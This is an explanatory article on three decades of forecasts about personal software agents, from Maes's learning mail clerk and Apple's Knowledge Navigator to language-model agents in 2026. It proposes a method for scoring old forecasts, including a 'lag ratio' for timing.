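# How three decades of forecasts about personal software agents turned out

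## What a personal software agent is

A personal software agent is a program that pursues goals on behalf of one person and chooses at least some of the steps itself. It might sort that person's mail, watch for news on a subject, book travel or buy things. Since the late 1980s, researchers and companies have repeatedly forecast that such programs would soon be part of ordinary life, and agents built on large language models have recently prompted a new round of forecasts. Judging the new forecasts by the record of the old ones requires care about what people predicted, because the word "agent" has covered very different programs, and a forecast can be right about what a program will do but wrong about how it will look or how many people will use it.

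### One trip, arranged twice

Planning a first trip to Boston on a computer usually takes a long series of small actions. The traveller opens an airline's site, types in the dates, sorts the flights by price, checks a second site for a lower fare, selects an aisle seat, requests a vegetarian meal, and then starts again with restaurants. Nothing happens between clicks. Using a computer this way, by performing every step oneself, is called direct manipulation. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term in 1982. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), a published debate with Maes, he explained that he had meant systems with rapid, incremental and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and feedback within a tenth of a second. He intended the term as praise, arguing that people who can see all the possibilities and make each choice themselves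 stay in control and so can take responsibility for the result.

The alternative is delegation, in which the user states a goal and leaves the steps to the program. The History of the Web's *AI History rhymes* quotes a 1996 New York Times passage in which an agent arranges its owner's first trip to Boston. The agent, which already has information about its owner's tastes, finds the cheapest fare, reserves the aisle seat and orders the vegetarian meal. It then searches a pool of people with similar tastes and recommends three small Italian restaurants in the North End.

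Delegation is only worthwhile, though, if stating the goal is less work than doing the job. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, made this a design rule for the Internet Softbot, a prototype agent at the University of Washington. The user filled in a form, the program translated it into a goal in formal logic, and a planner searched for a sequence of commands that would reach the goal. One test request was to fetch all of a certain researcher's technical reports that the user did not already have. The Softbot could not plan the whole job in advance because it did not have the reports' location. It first found the researcher's computer, checked what was there and which reports the user already had, and then planned the downloads.

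To name the cheapest direct flight, an agent must conclude that it has seen all of them. Human travel agents conclude this after checking their usual databases, probably without noticing. Etzioni and Weld had to build this step into the Softbot. After consulting the SABRE reservation system, the Softbot could treat its list of fares between two cities as complete. If it then learned of a new flight or a fare increase, it dropped that assumption and looked again.

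Even a good delegate, whether a person or a program, does a job a little differently from how the person delegating it would, so delegating means giving up some accuracy. Pattie Maes, the MIT computer scientist who opposed Shneiderman in their debate, conceded this in a 1995 interview kept in Elon University's database of old predictions. She thought people with too much to do would have to accept that tradeoff.

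### From the advice taker to the agent that watches

The idea is older than the personal computer. In *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series*, Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, traced it to John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence. In the late 1950s McCarthy expected that networks would one day supply information much as utilities supply power and light. People would then need a program to help them find things, which McCarthy called the "advice taker". It would perhaps be less clever than they were but expert at searching, and they would steer it by giving it advice. In McCarthy's own worked example, the program deduced that someone at a desk who needed to get to the airport should first walk to the car.

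The Tech's obituary *Oliver G. Selfridge ’45* (2008) credits Selfridge, another early researcher, with the term "intelligent agents". He used it for programs that observe changes in their environment and respond to them. He also expected machines to work out what their users wanted, which is not always what users ask for.

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, credit Kay and Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, with the proposal that people should hand over computer tasks to agents in the interface. Kay argued that nobody wants to spend hours looking through hundreds of networks for one useful item. Negroponte compared managing computer files to making a bed, a chore he knew how to do and was glad to leave to somebody else. In 1990 and 1991 Apple, Hewlett-Packard and Digital were producing videos of human-like assistants that Maes and Kozierok judged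 to be far beyond the techniques of the day.

Maes made the best-known case for a more modest kind of agent in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. In the extract that Elon University preserves, Maes begins by arguing that direct manipulation requires the user to start every task and monitor every event, and that untrained users would not be able to keep this up as computers and networks grew. This is an argument for delegation in general, but Maes also answered two questions that Brandeis University's course notes on the article, *Agents*, label competence and trust: how the agent comes to know enough to help, and why anyone would feel comfortable leaving things to it.

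Existing approaches answered neither question well. Some mail programs let users write their own sorting rules, but users had to notice when a rule would help, write it and keep it up to date. Some researchers had engineers load a program with knowledge about the task. This took an enormous amount of work, and the resulting program could not adjust to one person's habits and left the user relying on a stranger's judgment. Maes proposed an agent that would start with almost no knowledge and learn by watching its user.

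Maes and Kozierok describe how this worked in a prototype "mail clerk". Whenever the user dealt with a message, the program stored the situation (sender, recipients, words in the subject line, whether the user had read or answered the message) along with the action the user took. When a new message arrived, the program measured how much it differed from each stored situation. Features that had predicted the user's actions well counted for more, so if the user always filed one colleague's mail in the same folder, the sender's name counted heavily. The program then took the closest few situations, five for example, scored the actions stored with them, and predicted the one with the highest score.

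The agent also calculated a confidence level for each prediction. Confidence was high when the nearest example of the predicted action was much closer than the nearest example of any other action, and when there were many close examples. The agent suggested the action if confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking if it was above a higher "do-it" threshold, in which case it could report afterwards. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and could therefore require more confidence for actions that were hard to undo.

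The agent learned mainly by watching the user, but also from corrections and made-up examples, such as the user dragging an imaginary message from some sender into a folder. Maes's 1994 article added advice from other users' agents. The user's trust was supposed to grow with the agent's competence. The agent took over gradually and could justify a suggestion by pointing to earlier cases in which the user had done the same thing. According to Elon University, Maes suspected in 1995 that the mail agent would become a product within two years.

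Maes and Kozierok say that this kind of learning works only if the task involves a lot of repetition and different users repeat different things. Mail meets both conditions, but the Boston trip meets them only in part. An agent could pick up the aisle seat and the vegetarian meal from earlier journeys, but it has no restaurant choices to learn from if its owner has never eaten in the city. That is why the agent in the New York Times passage draws on a pool of people with similar tastes. Maes's group had already built services on that principle, and MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* describes one of them, a music recommender called HOMR. Users filled in a survey, and HOMR drew its recommendations from the other users whose answers were closest to theirs.

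### A word with loose edges

*Software Agents* (Millier, 1997), a conference tutorial by an Intel engineer, called "agent" a buzzword and much of the talk about agents pure hype. Part of the trouble was that nobody could say what separated agents from ordinary programs. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) compared about ten definitions then in use. One, from a leading textbook, required only that a system perceive its environment and act on it. Every program meets that definition if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting.

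Franklin and Graesser proposed a narrower definition, in which an agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it will sense later. A thermostat meets this definition, as they acknowledge. A payroll program does not, because it runs once and stops, and the checks it prints do not normally change what it reads next time. A spell checker that waits for a command does not qualify either, but one that does the same task while a person types might.

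Researchers also drew up lists of properties. Etzioni and Weld's list is a long one that includes a believable personality and the ability to move between machines, and they noted that no existing agent had everything on it. Four of the properties matter most for old forecasts. An autonomous program exercises some control over its own actions. A goal-directed one accepts a high-level request and decides how and where to satisfy it. An adaptive one changes with experience, above all to suit its user, and a continuously running one keeps going instead of computing an answer and stopping. Here is how four familiar kinds of program compare:

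| Program | Autonomous | Goal-directed | Adaptive | Continuously running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter with the user's own rules | Barely | No | No | Yes |
| Web search engine of the mid-1990s | Yes, when it indexes the Web | Weakly: it matches keywords | No | The indexing, yes; a search, no |
| Voice assistant of the 2010s | Within narrow limits | For short, single requests | Somewhat | It listens all the time but mostly waits for a command |
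| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Partly, for example through saved notes about the user | Often only until the task is done |

Software companies sold mail filters as agents, but in *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article for general readers, Maes thought that the agents then on sale barely deserved the name because they were only as good as the rules their owners wrote. Etzioni and Weld applied the term to search engines. They called Lycos and WebCrawler "indexing agents", described them as the most popular agents on the Web, and compared them to taxi drivers who take passengers to an address, possibly the wrong one, and leave them there. MIT News reports that Maes distinguished a "user bot", which knows one person's habits and acts for that person, from a "task bot", which does a job for everybody on the network, such as indexing the Web. Under that distinction, early search engines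 were task bots and not personal agents.

Voice assistants serve one person at a time, but for a long time they could do only a narrow range of tasks. Rudnicky and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2016) observed that the assistants of the time were limited to specific applications. Someone whose errand involved several applications, as a trip usually does, had to manage the connections between them. A language-model agent, built on a large language model that can call tools or operate a computer, has far more freedom to choose its steps. It does less well on continuous operation, the last column, since many such agents stop when the task is finished. But that standard was always partly an aspiration. The Softbot ran continuously in principle but rarely lasted more than a few days before it needed a restart.

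Some researchers concluded that the word "agent" describes a way of looking at a program as much as the program itself. Slides from the MIT Media Lab recommend an "agential stance", in which the user thinks of the software as an assistant rather than a toolbox. In the 1997 debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Shneiderman replied that a colleague had borrowed the camera to photograph the debate without knowing which part of the frame it focused on, and that almost all the pictures came out blurred. Because the word is so loose, the same forecast can be judged right or wrong depending on what the reader counts as an agent.

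### Four waves of forecasts, three kinds of claim

The forecasts came in four waves. In the 1990s, researchers and companies predicted interface agents like Maes's mail clerk, and mobile agents, programs that would travel from one computer to another to carry out tasks for their owners. From about 2001, attention moved to the Semantic Web, a plan for publishers to label the facts on their pages using ontologies (shared, formal lists of concepts and their meanings) so that agents from different makers could interpret the pages and one another's messages. In the 2010s, voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, and chatbots inside messaging services, prompted predictions that conversation would replace many apps and websites. The fourth wave, since 2023, concerns language-model agents.

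All four waves mix three kinds of claim. A capability claim is a forecast that agents will be able to do a certain task by a certain date. For example, Etzioni and Weld predicted in 1995 that within two years a new type of agent would choose among the existing search indexes by cost, coverage and speed, and weed out poor results.

An adoption claim is a forecast that a certain share of people will use agents, or spend a certain sum through them, by a certain date. "One in four online adults will buy something through an agent by the end of 2030" would be a complete example. Many real claims are vaguer. Maes wrote in *Intelligent Software* that the average person would have many digital proxies working in different places at once, which implies widespread use but gives no date.

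Form claims are about how agents will work or look. Tebbutt (1989), in *Nicholas Negroponte on the computer as a theatrical experience*, reports a talk in which Negroponte predicted that the desktop, with its icons and folders, would last ten more years. A kind of theater would then replace it, with speech, animation and a society of agents inside the machine. Maes also expected agents to appear on the screen as living characters with facial expressions. Etzioni and Weld forecast the opposite for business software and operating systems, where they thought people would have no patience with cute personalities. They and Maes agreed that people would hand over more of their work to agents. A program that booked the whole Boston trip without showing a face would support that shared expectation and contradict Maes's forecast about form. If only a few enthusiasts used it, the adoption claim would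 not yet have come true.

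## How to score an old forecast

Scoring an old forecast takes six steps. The scorer should complete the first four before looking at the outcome, because someone who already knows the outcome can easily adjust the question to fit it.

1. Collect forecasts whether or not they came true.
2. Keep those that describe something observable, and exclude the rest.
3. Split each one into separate claims about capability, adoption and form.
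4. Fix the date by which each claim was due and the threshold it had to reach.
5. Find out when, if ever, events reached that threshold.
6. Score timing and form separately.

Nobody can follow this order perfectly with forecasts about software agents, since anyone scoring them today already knows some of the results. But written rules let others see where a score came from and change it if they disagree.

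### Which forecasts to count

Famous forecasts are a bad sample to score because too many of them are extreme failures or successes. A January 2005 New York Times article on internet predictions, quoted in umedamochio's *Internet Predictions Database* (2005), mentions two well-known examples. Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment, said in 1977 that nobody had a reason to want a computer at home, and Harry Warner of Warner Brothers wondered who would want to hear actors talk. People repeat these remarks because they were so wrong, and they repeat a few others because they came true almost exactly. A forecast that came true six years late and in a slightly different form doesn't make much of a story.

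The Times article was about a partial remedy, Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*. Funded by the university and Pew Research, it contains more than 4,200 statements about the future of computer networks, made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates. Elon University says the team spent a month choosing 200 internet personalities and eight months searching for their names in books, newspapers and magazines. The team recorded every prediction it came across, whoever had made it, drawing on nearly 500 publications. It did not mark the statements right or wrong, because it thought most of them were too recent to judge. The database is especially useful for scoring because the team included predictions regardless of whether they came true.

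It is also much broader than the collection in an earlier Elon study. *Forecasting the Internet*, by Book and Frontani, used 244 statements, and its two main sources were the New York Times and Wired magazine.

The larger database still favors people with a platform, because the search began with known names and covered only published remarks. Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who both wrote books full of predictions, are slightly over-represented. Such people aren't necessarily better forecasters. Book and Frontani cite research in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts to anticipate a technology's success, but a database of published remarks would miss the seniors' forecasts. The compilers also looked for cue words, which Elon University lists, above all "will" and its variants. People who expected agents to change very little had less reason to write sentences with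 those words, so the database probably understates how much doubt there was. Many of the quotations had also passed through a reporter and an editor. The collection stops in 1995 and concerns the internet in general, so it is no use for the later waves of forecasts about agents.

Many of the statements also cannot be scored. In one sample that Elon University displays, a writer suggested that "maybe" a website could ask buyers to review their purchases, which no outcome could contradict. Another writer expected that in 15 years people would very commonly feel that cyberspace had become the anchor of their careers. That forecast has a date, but scoring it would require a survey that asked people whether they felt this way.

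Scorers also need a rule for excluding forecasts, and they have to set it before scoring begins. Between 2005 and 2011, Elon and Pew asked experts four times what life would be like in 2020. They later chose eight trends from the answers, and Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) examines how those forecasts fared. The report is informative about the eight trends, but it can't provide a success rate for the experts because the people who chose the trends already knew what had happened.

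### What had to happen, and by when

A forecast that most travelers would send animated agents to book their trips by 2000 makes three claims, about capability (agents could book trips), adoption (most travelers would use them) and form (the agents would be animated). Each claim gets its own verdict, because marking the whole forecast wrong would hide whatever the forecaster got right.

Each claim needs a threshold, because a technology arrives in stages. The first stage is a working demonstration, even if only in a laboratory. The second is a product on sale to ordinary people. The third, common use, begins when one in ten online adults use the technology, and the fourth, general use, begins when one in four do. These stages can be decades apart. The mouse, for example, was first demonstrated publicly in 1968 but became ubiquitous only in the mid-1990s. A capability claim is met at the product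 stage, unless the forecaster was plainly talking about laboratories. An adoption claim is met when use reaches the share the forecaster named. If the forecaster said only "most people" or "everybody", general use is already a generous threshold.

A scorer can be too generous at any point in this step. Quartz, looking back at mid-1990s forecasts, treats Gates's "wallet PC" as the right concept with the wrong name and somewhat inaccurate timing. That may be fair, but a reader who forgives the name, then the date, and then any missing features will find few forecasts that failed. It helps to write down what would count as a failure before scoring.

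The word "agent" causes a similar problem, since its meaning has widened and narrowed. In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) admits that he was still arguing in October 2024 about whether the word meant anything useful. The forecasts of the 1990s came true almost at once, with search engines, if every program that answers a request is an agent, but they took far longer if an agent must choose some of its own steps. A fair score uses the meaning the forecaster had in mind, and the forecaster's examples are usually the best evidence of it. Maes's example was the learning mail clerk, so a mail filter with hand-written rules would not fulfill her forecast.

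### The lag ratio

Bob Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet network, thought that the hardest part of prediction was to get the timing right, according to Press (2017), in *The Knowledge Navigator*. The lag ratio measures how far wrong the timing was. It is the number of years from the forecast to arrival, divided by the number of years the forecaster allowed:

lag ratio = (year of arrival − year of forecast) ÷ (year due − year of forecast)

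Suppose a forecaster in 1995 expected one in ten online adults to book travel through agents by 2000, and the share reached one in ten in 2010. The forecaster allowed five years and the change took fifteen, so the lag ratio is 15/5, or 3. A ratio of 1 means the change came on time, and a lower ratio means it came early.

The ratio makes short and long forecasts comparable, but it penalizes short ones more for the same delay. A four-year delay gives a one-year forecast a ratio of 5 and a twenty-year forecast a ratio of 1.2, so it helps to state the delay in years too.

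An open forecast, one that events have not yet fulfilled, has no lag ratio until its date passes. After that, its ratio has a lower limit that rises every year. If the share of people booking through agents were still below one in ten at the end of 2026, the ratio for the 1995 forecast would be at least 31 ÷ 5, or about 6. Leaving open forecasts out of an average makes forecasters look more accurate than they were, because the slowest forecasts are the ones still open. Counting them at their current lower limit has the same effect, but to a lesser degree. The median is safer when most of the forecasts have closed. Given ratios of 1, 1.5, 2, "at least 4" and "at least 6", the median is 2 however long the last two take.

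A forecast with no date gets no lag ratio. If the forecaster wrote "soon" or "in the near future", a scorer can at best try several deadlines and show how much the result depends on them.

Claims about what form agents would take need only a rough scale of right, partly right or wrong. They can't be scored until the agents exist.

### Apple's Knowledge Navigator

In October 1987 John Sculley, then Apple's chief executive, ended a speech at Educom, a conference on computing in higher education, with a five-minute film that became known as *Knowledge Navigator*. In the film, a professor opens a tablet computer, and a software assistant, shown as a man in a bow tie, tells him who has called. The assistant also finds a research paper from a vague description, gathers data for a lecture on deforestation in the Amazon, and announces a video call from a colleague.

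On October 4, 2011, Apple announced that its new iPhone would include the voice assistant Siri. Techdirt's *Did Apple Spill The Beans On Its New Voice Assistant Product* (2011) quotes the blogger Andy Baio, who worked out that the film takes place on September 16, 2011. The professor's calendar shows September 16, and he asks for a paper from "about five years ago" that dates from 2006. Rose (2011), in *Apple Predicted Siri 24 Years Ago So Perfectly It’s Scary*, marveled that Apple had been off by only 18 days.

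The lag ratio is 1.0 by launch date. But Siri was already in Apple's App Store in early February 2010, as an independent company's app, about a week after Gruber (2010) gave a talk on such programs, *Big Think Small Screen*. Measured against the App Store launch, the film's date was 19 months too late.

The film's date is also far too uncertain to support a margin of 18 days. "About five years" fits 2010 or 2012 nearly as well as 2011, and Alex4D's *Almost time for the Knowledge Navigator* (2009), written before Siri was on sale, puts the film in 2010. A Techdirt reader objected that September 16, 2011 was a Friday, not a Wednesday. The date did fall on a Wednesday in 1987, when Apple was making the film, so whoever designed the professor's calendar may have copied that year's.

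Siri also did much less than the film's bow-tied assistant. The feature most wanted in *Archive for October 12, 2011* (2011) was the ability to create tasks in another company's to-do program, but Siri then worked only with Apple's built-in apps. Six years later Press found that Siri, Alexa and their competitors were still far from matching the film assistant's versatility and understanding. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence inches closer to Apple's 1987 Knowledge Navigator* (2024) suggested that Apple's latest AI features were arguably about to make the film come true, and that year Willison was fascinated by how close the newest demonstrations were getting. The film cannot both have come true in 2011 and have been about to come true in 2024. Writers in 2011 were satisfied with a phone that answered spoken questions, while those in 2024 had in mind an assistant that could do the professor's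 research.

The film's predictions about form were good for the tablet and spoken conversation but poor for the agent's face, because Siri, as Rose observed, is a disembodied voice.

This assumes that the date was a forecast, but the makers' accounts suggest that it was not. According to Dubberly Design Office (2007), Sculley wanted a picture of the future of computing, and the team proposed a short "science-fiction video", which it made in about six weeks for about $60,000. The assistant talks because the audience would otherwise have had to watch a silent professor pointing mysteriously at a screen. The makers expected everyone to recognize the film as science fiction because the computer held a conversation. Bud Colligan, who ran Apple's marketing to universities and paid for the film, wrote on Dubberly Design Office's site in 2011 that it had nothing to do with Apple's product strategy.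 Dubberly (2024), in *Making Knowledge Navigator*, adds that the film matters as an example of using video to prototype software that does not exist, not as a technology forecast. The date of September 16, 2011 should therefore drop out at the second step.

Sculley did make a forecast, however. His 1987 book *Odyssey* says that Apple should have a machine of this kind early in the twenty-first century. Thirty years later he told Press that the film had tried to map out what might seem obvious to everybody in twenty years, which would mean about 2007. The book is better evidence, because Sculley's memory may have shifted after Siri appeared. If "early" ends in 2010, he allowed 23 years. Dubberly gives two arrival dates for the intelligent agents in the film, 2011 for Siri and 2022 for ChatGPT, and the result depends heavily on which of them counts:

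| Source of the due date | Arrival | Years allowed | Years taken | Lag ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film's calendar, 2011 | Siri as an app, 2010 | 24 | 23 | 0.96 |
| The film's calendar, 2011 | Siri on the iPhone, 2011 | 24 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Sculley's book, about 2010 | Siri on the iPhone, 2011 | 23 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Sculley's book, about 2010 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 23 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Sculley's recollection, about 2007 | Siri on the iPhone, 2011 | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
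| Sculley's recollection, about 2007 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 20 | 35 | 1.75 |

The fourth row comes closest to what Sculley promised, a machine that would interpret and explain what it found. Even that row slightly overstates his accuracy, since ChatGPT at launch could converse but could not search the web or place a call. A ratio of 1.5 or a little more is still respectable for a forecast more than twenty years out.

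It is also one of many possible results. Dubberly lists five further films from Apple, including *Project 2000* and *Healthcare 2008*, and others from Hewlett-Packard, AT&T and Sun Microsystems, whose *Starfire* showed a workstation of 2004. With so many films about the future, one was quite likely to have a date close to some product launch, and people remembered that one in 2011.

### Nielsen grades his own papers

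Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in software usability, reviewed two of his old papers more systematically. Nielsen (1993), in *Noncommand User Interfaces*, argued that computers would infer what people wanted by observing them instead of waiting for precise commands. Gentner and Nielsen (1996) reversed Apple's Macintosh design principles one by one and arrived at an interface in which expert users would rely on language and share control with agents.

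In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, Nielsen (2026) scored each of 23 predictions from the two papers from 0 to 100%. The first paper earned 855 points over 12 predictions and the second 780 over 11, an average of 71% for each. Some of his procedure is worth copying. He graded whole tables from the papers instead of picking flattering sentences, published every score, admitted the conflict of interest and invited readers to regrade him. He gave only 25% to the prediction that users would be experts willing to spend years learning.

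But the scale gives a single score for what people can do and how they do it. Nielsen predicted that ordinary people would write programs by demonstrating what they wanted or by drawing graphical rules. They now do it by describing the program in English, so he gave himself half credit. Two separate scores would be more informative, because they would show that he was right about the capability but wrong about the method.

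He did not lower his grades for lateness, reasoning that the delay affects nearly every prediction and that neither paper predicted a full system within a decade. He is right about the full system, which the 1993 paper calls very unlikely within ten years. But that paper also has a table of computer generations in which the fifth, with noncommand interfaces for "everybody", starts in 1996. This is the clearest date in either paper, and it is not among the 23 predictions he graded. The 1996 paper is vaguer about timing. It discusses interfaces for the "near future" and says the full system might not appear for "several years to come".

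Nielsen dates the arrival to 2023, 30 years after the first paper and 27 after the second. One simple way to penalize lateness is to divide each paper's points by its lag ratio, so that a prediction that took three times as long as allowed keeps a third of its points. With the strictest deadline for the 1993 paper, 1996, the ratio is 30 ÷ 3 = 10, and 855 points shrink to 85.5. Applying the same rule to both papers, with several possible deadlines, gives these grades:

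| Deadline | Lag ratio, 1993 paper | Lag ratio, 1996 paper | Grade over all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as Nielsen has it | – | – | 71% |
| 2011 for both | 1.7 | 1.8 | 41% |
| Ten years after each paper | 3.0 | 2.7 | 25% |
| 1996 for the first, 2001 for the second | 10 | 5.4 | 10% |

The 2011 deadline is probably the fairest. In Nielsen's table, the two generations before the fifth lasted fifteen years each, so a fifth of the same length would have ended around then, and fifteen years is a generous reading of "near future". The penalty is arbitrary, and a gentler formula would produce higher grades, which is a good reason to report the two results separately: about 71% for content, by Nielsen's own marking, and a lag ratio of about 1.7 or 1.8 on a lenient deadline.

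Nielsen's lenient grading affects the overall grade much less than the deadline does. The 1996 paper explicitly did not propose a natural-language interface, which its authors expected to remain science fiction for some time. They wanted "a pidgin language for computers", closer to the typed commands of a text adventure game. Nielsen still gave the prediction about language 95%. Cutting that to 50% lowers the overall grade from 71% to 69%, and also halving his one perfect score lowers it to 67%.

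The choice of 2023 as the arrival date is more doubtful. In May 2023, Nielsen wrote in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* that tools like ChatGPT fell short of his noncommand systems because the user still had to tell them what outcome to produce. A noncommand system acts as a side effect of what the user is doing anyway, like a car that unlocks when the driver pulls the door handle. Yet in 2026 he wrote that noncommand interfaces had shipped in 2023.

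The 1993 paper gives some support to both views. It defines the new interfaces by the absence of "specific and precise commands", and a loosely worded request to ChatGPT is hardly a precise command. But its examples suggest a stricter standard. In one, a video game tracks the player's eyes and keeps the paddle under the ball while the player watches the ball. By that standard, the paper's central forecast has not yet come true after 33 years, and its lag ratio is at least 1.8 even if we allow 18 years for the forecast.

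## When the promised tasks became possible and common

In 1999 Nwana and Ndumu, who built agents at British Telecom's laboratories, looked back on five years of excitement about agents in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* and were disappointed. They listed requests that a really useful information agent would carry out, and concluded that virtually no such agent existed. They thought the best work was arguably still the Internet Softbot of 1994. Their list is useful for judging old forecasts because it names specific tasks and they wrote it before anyone knew which ones software would manage first.

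### The requests of 1999

They came up with one request themselves, for a report on the latest financial results of a company's six main competitors, using internet sources and spending no more than £400 on access fees. They borrowed the rest from two earlier writers. For mail, the agent should set aside everything from the past two days except messages about the pension plan, or summarize Bob's messages and present the summary when the user had 15 minutes free. It should also tell the user which day in February they had lunch with John, circulate a draft and report when colleagues had read it, order new papers about agents for the user's library, and keep the user updated on the Iraq crisis. The easiest request was to gather information about golf from websites.

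A secretary could have done any of these jobs, but for a program each one combined several unsolved problems. The program had to find out which sources existed, interpret the terms each source used, plan the steps, and detect changes. Most facts on the web were in pages laid out for human readers, so an agent had to learn where on the page to look and relearn it whenever the layout changed.

Forecasters also repeatedly described three tasks in which the agent acts as well as informs: scheduling a meeting, booking a trip, and buying something without asking for approval. In Nwana and Ndumu's running example, a traveler's agent would deal with the agents of airlines, hotels and railways. It would arrange the flight and hotel before the local transport, order a taxi to meet the train, and then watch for strikes or bad weather that required a new plan.

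### When each task arrived

In the table below, a task counts as done when people can delegate it to a program, whatever the program's makers called it. Better tools for direct manipulation do not count. Expedia, for example, has let people book their own flights since 1996, but travelers still compare and choose the flights themselves.

| Task | First demonstration | First product | Common use (one in ten) | General use (one in four) |
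|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter mail | 1993: MIT's mail clerk | 2002: the junk filter in Apple's Mail program | About 2003 | About 2005 |
| Summarize mail | About 2001: university prototypes | 2023: Microsoft's and Google's mail programs | Probably about 2025 | Not established |
| Recall a lunch date | 1996: the Remembrance Agent, in part | 2004: desktop search; 2023: an answer in words | About 2008, by search | About 2011, by search |
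| Report on six competitors | 2021: OpenAI's WebGPT, in part | 2024: Gemini Deep Research, without the budget | Not established | Not established |
| Keep the user informed on a subject | 1994: SIFT, at Stanford | About 1995: paid news-clipping services | About 2000 | About 2005 |
| Schedule a meeting | 1993–94: prototypes at MIT and Carnegie Mellon | 2016: x.ai, with human help | Not yet | Not yet |
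| Book a trip | 1998: British Telecom's travel assistant | 2025: OpenAI's Operator | Not yet | Not yet |
| Buy without approval | 1996: MIT's Kasbah marketplace | 2016: automatic refills; 2025: purchases at a set price | 2026 at the earliest | Not yet |

The demonstrations are early and well known, but they may not be the first. The dates for common and general use before 2023 are estimates based on the spread of the services that did each job. They could easily be wrong by two or three years, which matters most for short forecasts.

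Mail filtering has the clearest dates. Apple's junk filter learned from the messages its user marked as junk and then moved similar ones automatically, but this was only one of the mail clerk's jobs. By a stricter standard, the date might be 2010, when Gmail's Priority Inbox began to learn which messages each user cared about.

Summaries are harder to date because mail programs offer them to people who never asked for them. Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 American adults in March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Half had used an AI service in the past week, and 41% of those had at some time used one to summarize or analyze a long document or web page. That is about one adult in five, but the question was not specifically about mail.

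When software could first answer the question about lunch with John depends on what counts as an answer. The Remembrance Agent displayed old notes related to whatever its user was typing, but it did not answer questions. With desktop search, a user could type "lunch John" and read the date off the calendar entry. This worked only if the calendar was on the computer, so the dates in the table follow the spread of smartphones. In 2023, Google's chatbot, then called Bard, became able to answer questions from its user's own mail.

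Gemini Deep Research comes close to producing the report on six competitors. It proposes a plan, searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with links to its sources. It does not buy access to anything, so users do not have to trust it with the £400. The budget has turned out to be mostly unnecessary for this request, since companies listed on a stock exchange publish their results for free.

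Scheduling assistants had a weak start. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon built CAP, which learned how its user liked to arrange meetings. The group admitted that nobody had yet shown that such learning would significantly reduce the user's workload, and Nwana and Ndumu, who quote this admission, thought the question was still open in 1999. The startup x.ai sold an assistant that negotiated times by email, but employees checked part of its work. Many people now send a link to their free times instead, and the guest picks one.

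Nwana and Ndumu's own project, British Telecom's 1998 travel assistant, remained a demonstration system. A general-purpose agent that could book a trip on ordinary websites went on sale only in January 2025, when OpenAI offered Operator to American subscribers who paid $200 a month. Users still had to take over the browser to pay for the trip.

The last row covers two kinds of automatic purchase. In the first, the program decides only when to buy. Some printers have ordered their own ink since 2016, but the owner chose the product in advance. In 2025 Amazon's shopping assistant began to buy an item once its price fell to a level the customer had set. The second kind is a much bigger step, because the agent also decides what to buy and pays without asking. Forecasters often had this second kind in mind, and the 2016 date is irrelevant for a scorer who requires it.

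Tasks that only involve information, other than writing summaries or reports, reached general use by about 2005 or 2011. None of the three tasks in which a program commits its owner to something has clearly reached even common use. So a forecaster who wrote in 1995 that agents would "find and buy" things by 2005 was nearly right about finding but at least two decades early about buying.

### Programs that nobody called agents

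By the time ordinary people had software that did these jobs, hardly anyone called it an agent. In 1999, search engines could already handle the request about golf if the user was willing to read the pages. Nwana and Ndumu partly conceded this. They thought the field was still well short of its promise unless services like MetaCrawler, which sent a query to several search engines at once, counted as information agents.

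Spam filters took over part of the mail clerk's work. News alerts and personalized start pages kept people informed about subjects they had chosen, and shared online documents removed the need to circulate drafts. Recommendations have the most direct link to agent research. Nwana and Ndumu note that prototypes from Maes's group and other laboratories recommended films, CDs and books to users from a profile. Amazon and Netflix built the same service into their sites, and it became familiar to almost everyone who shopped or rented films online.

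The forecasts were right about what these programs would be able to do but only partly right about their form, because the programs do not work for one person alone. Amazon's recommendations partly serve Amazon, which profits when customers buy more, and a social network's feed selects whatever keeps people reading. Search engines and spam filters serve their users better, but a company runs them for millions of people at once and can change them without asking anyone. The forecasters had promised an assistant with information about its owner from every site and program, but people got a separate helper inside each service, with information only about what they did there.

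### What agents can do in late 2026

Language-model agents come much closer to that promise because they can use the same websites and programs as their owners. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced a model that can fill out online forms, organize a calendar, research a subject on the web and draft summaries in its user's email program. When an instruction leaves something out, the model makes routine assumptions but waits for the user before making a consequential decision. Maes's mail clerk used two confidence thresholds for the same purpose, but the user set them. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived in ChatGPT Work in November, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

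Companies have taken restaurant booking further than any other errand. According to *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026), Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, began reserving tables for American users in November 2025. The feature reached Britain in April 2026 with eight partner services, including OpenTable and TheFork. ChatGPT added table booking through Yelp in August, the same month Google Maps began taking food orders. These features depend on agreements with booking companies, so they work smoothly but only with those partners.

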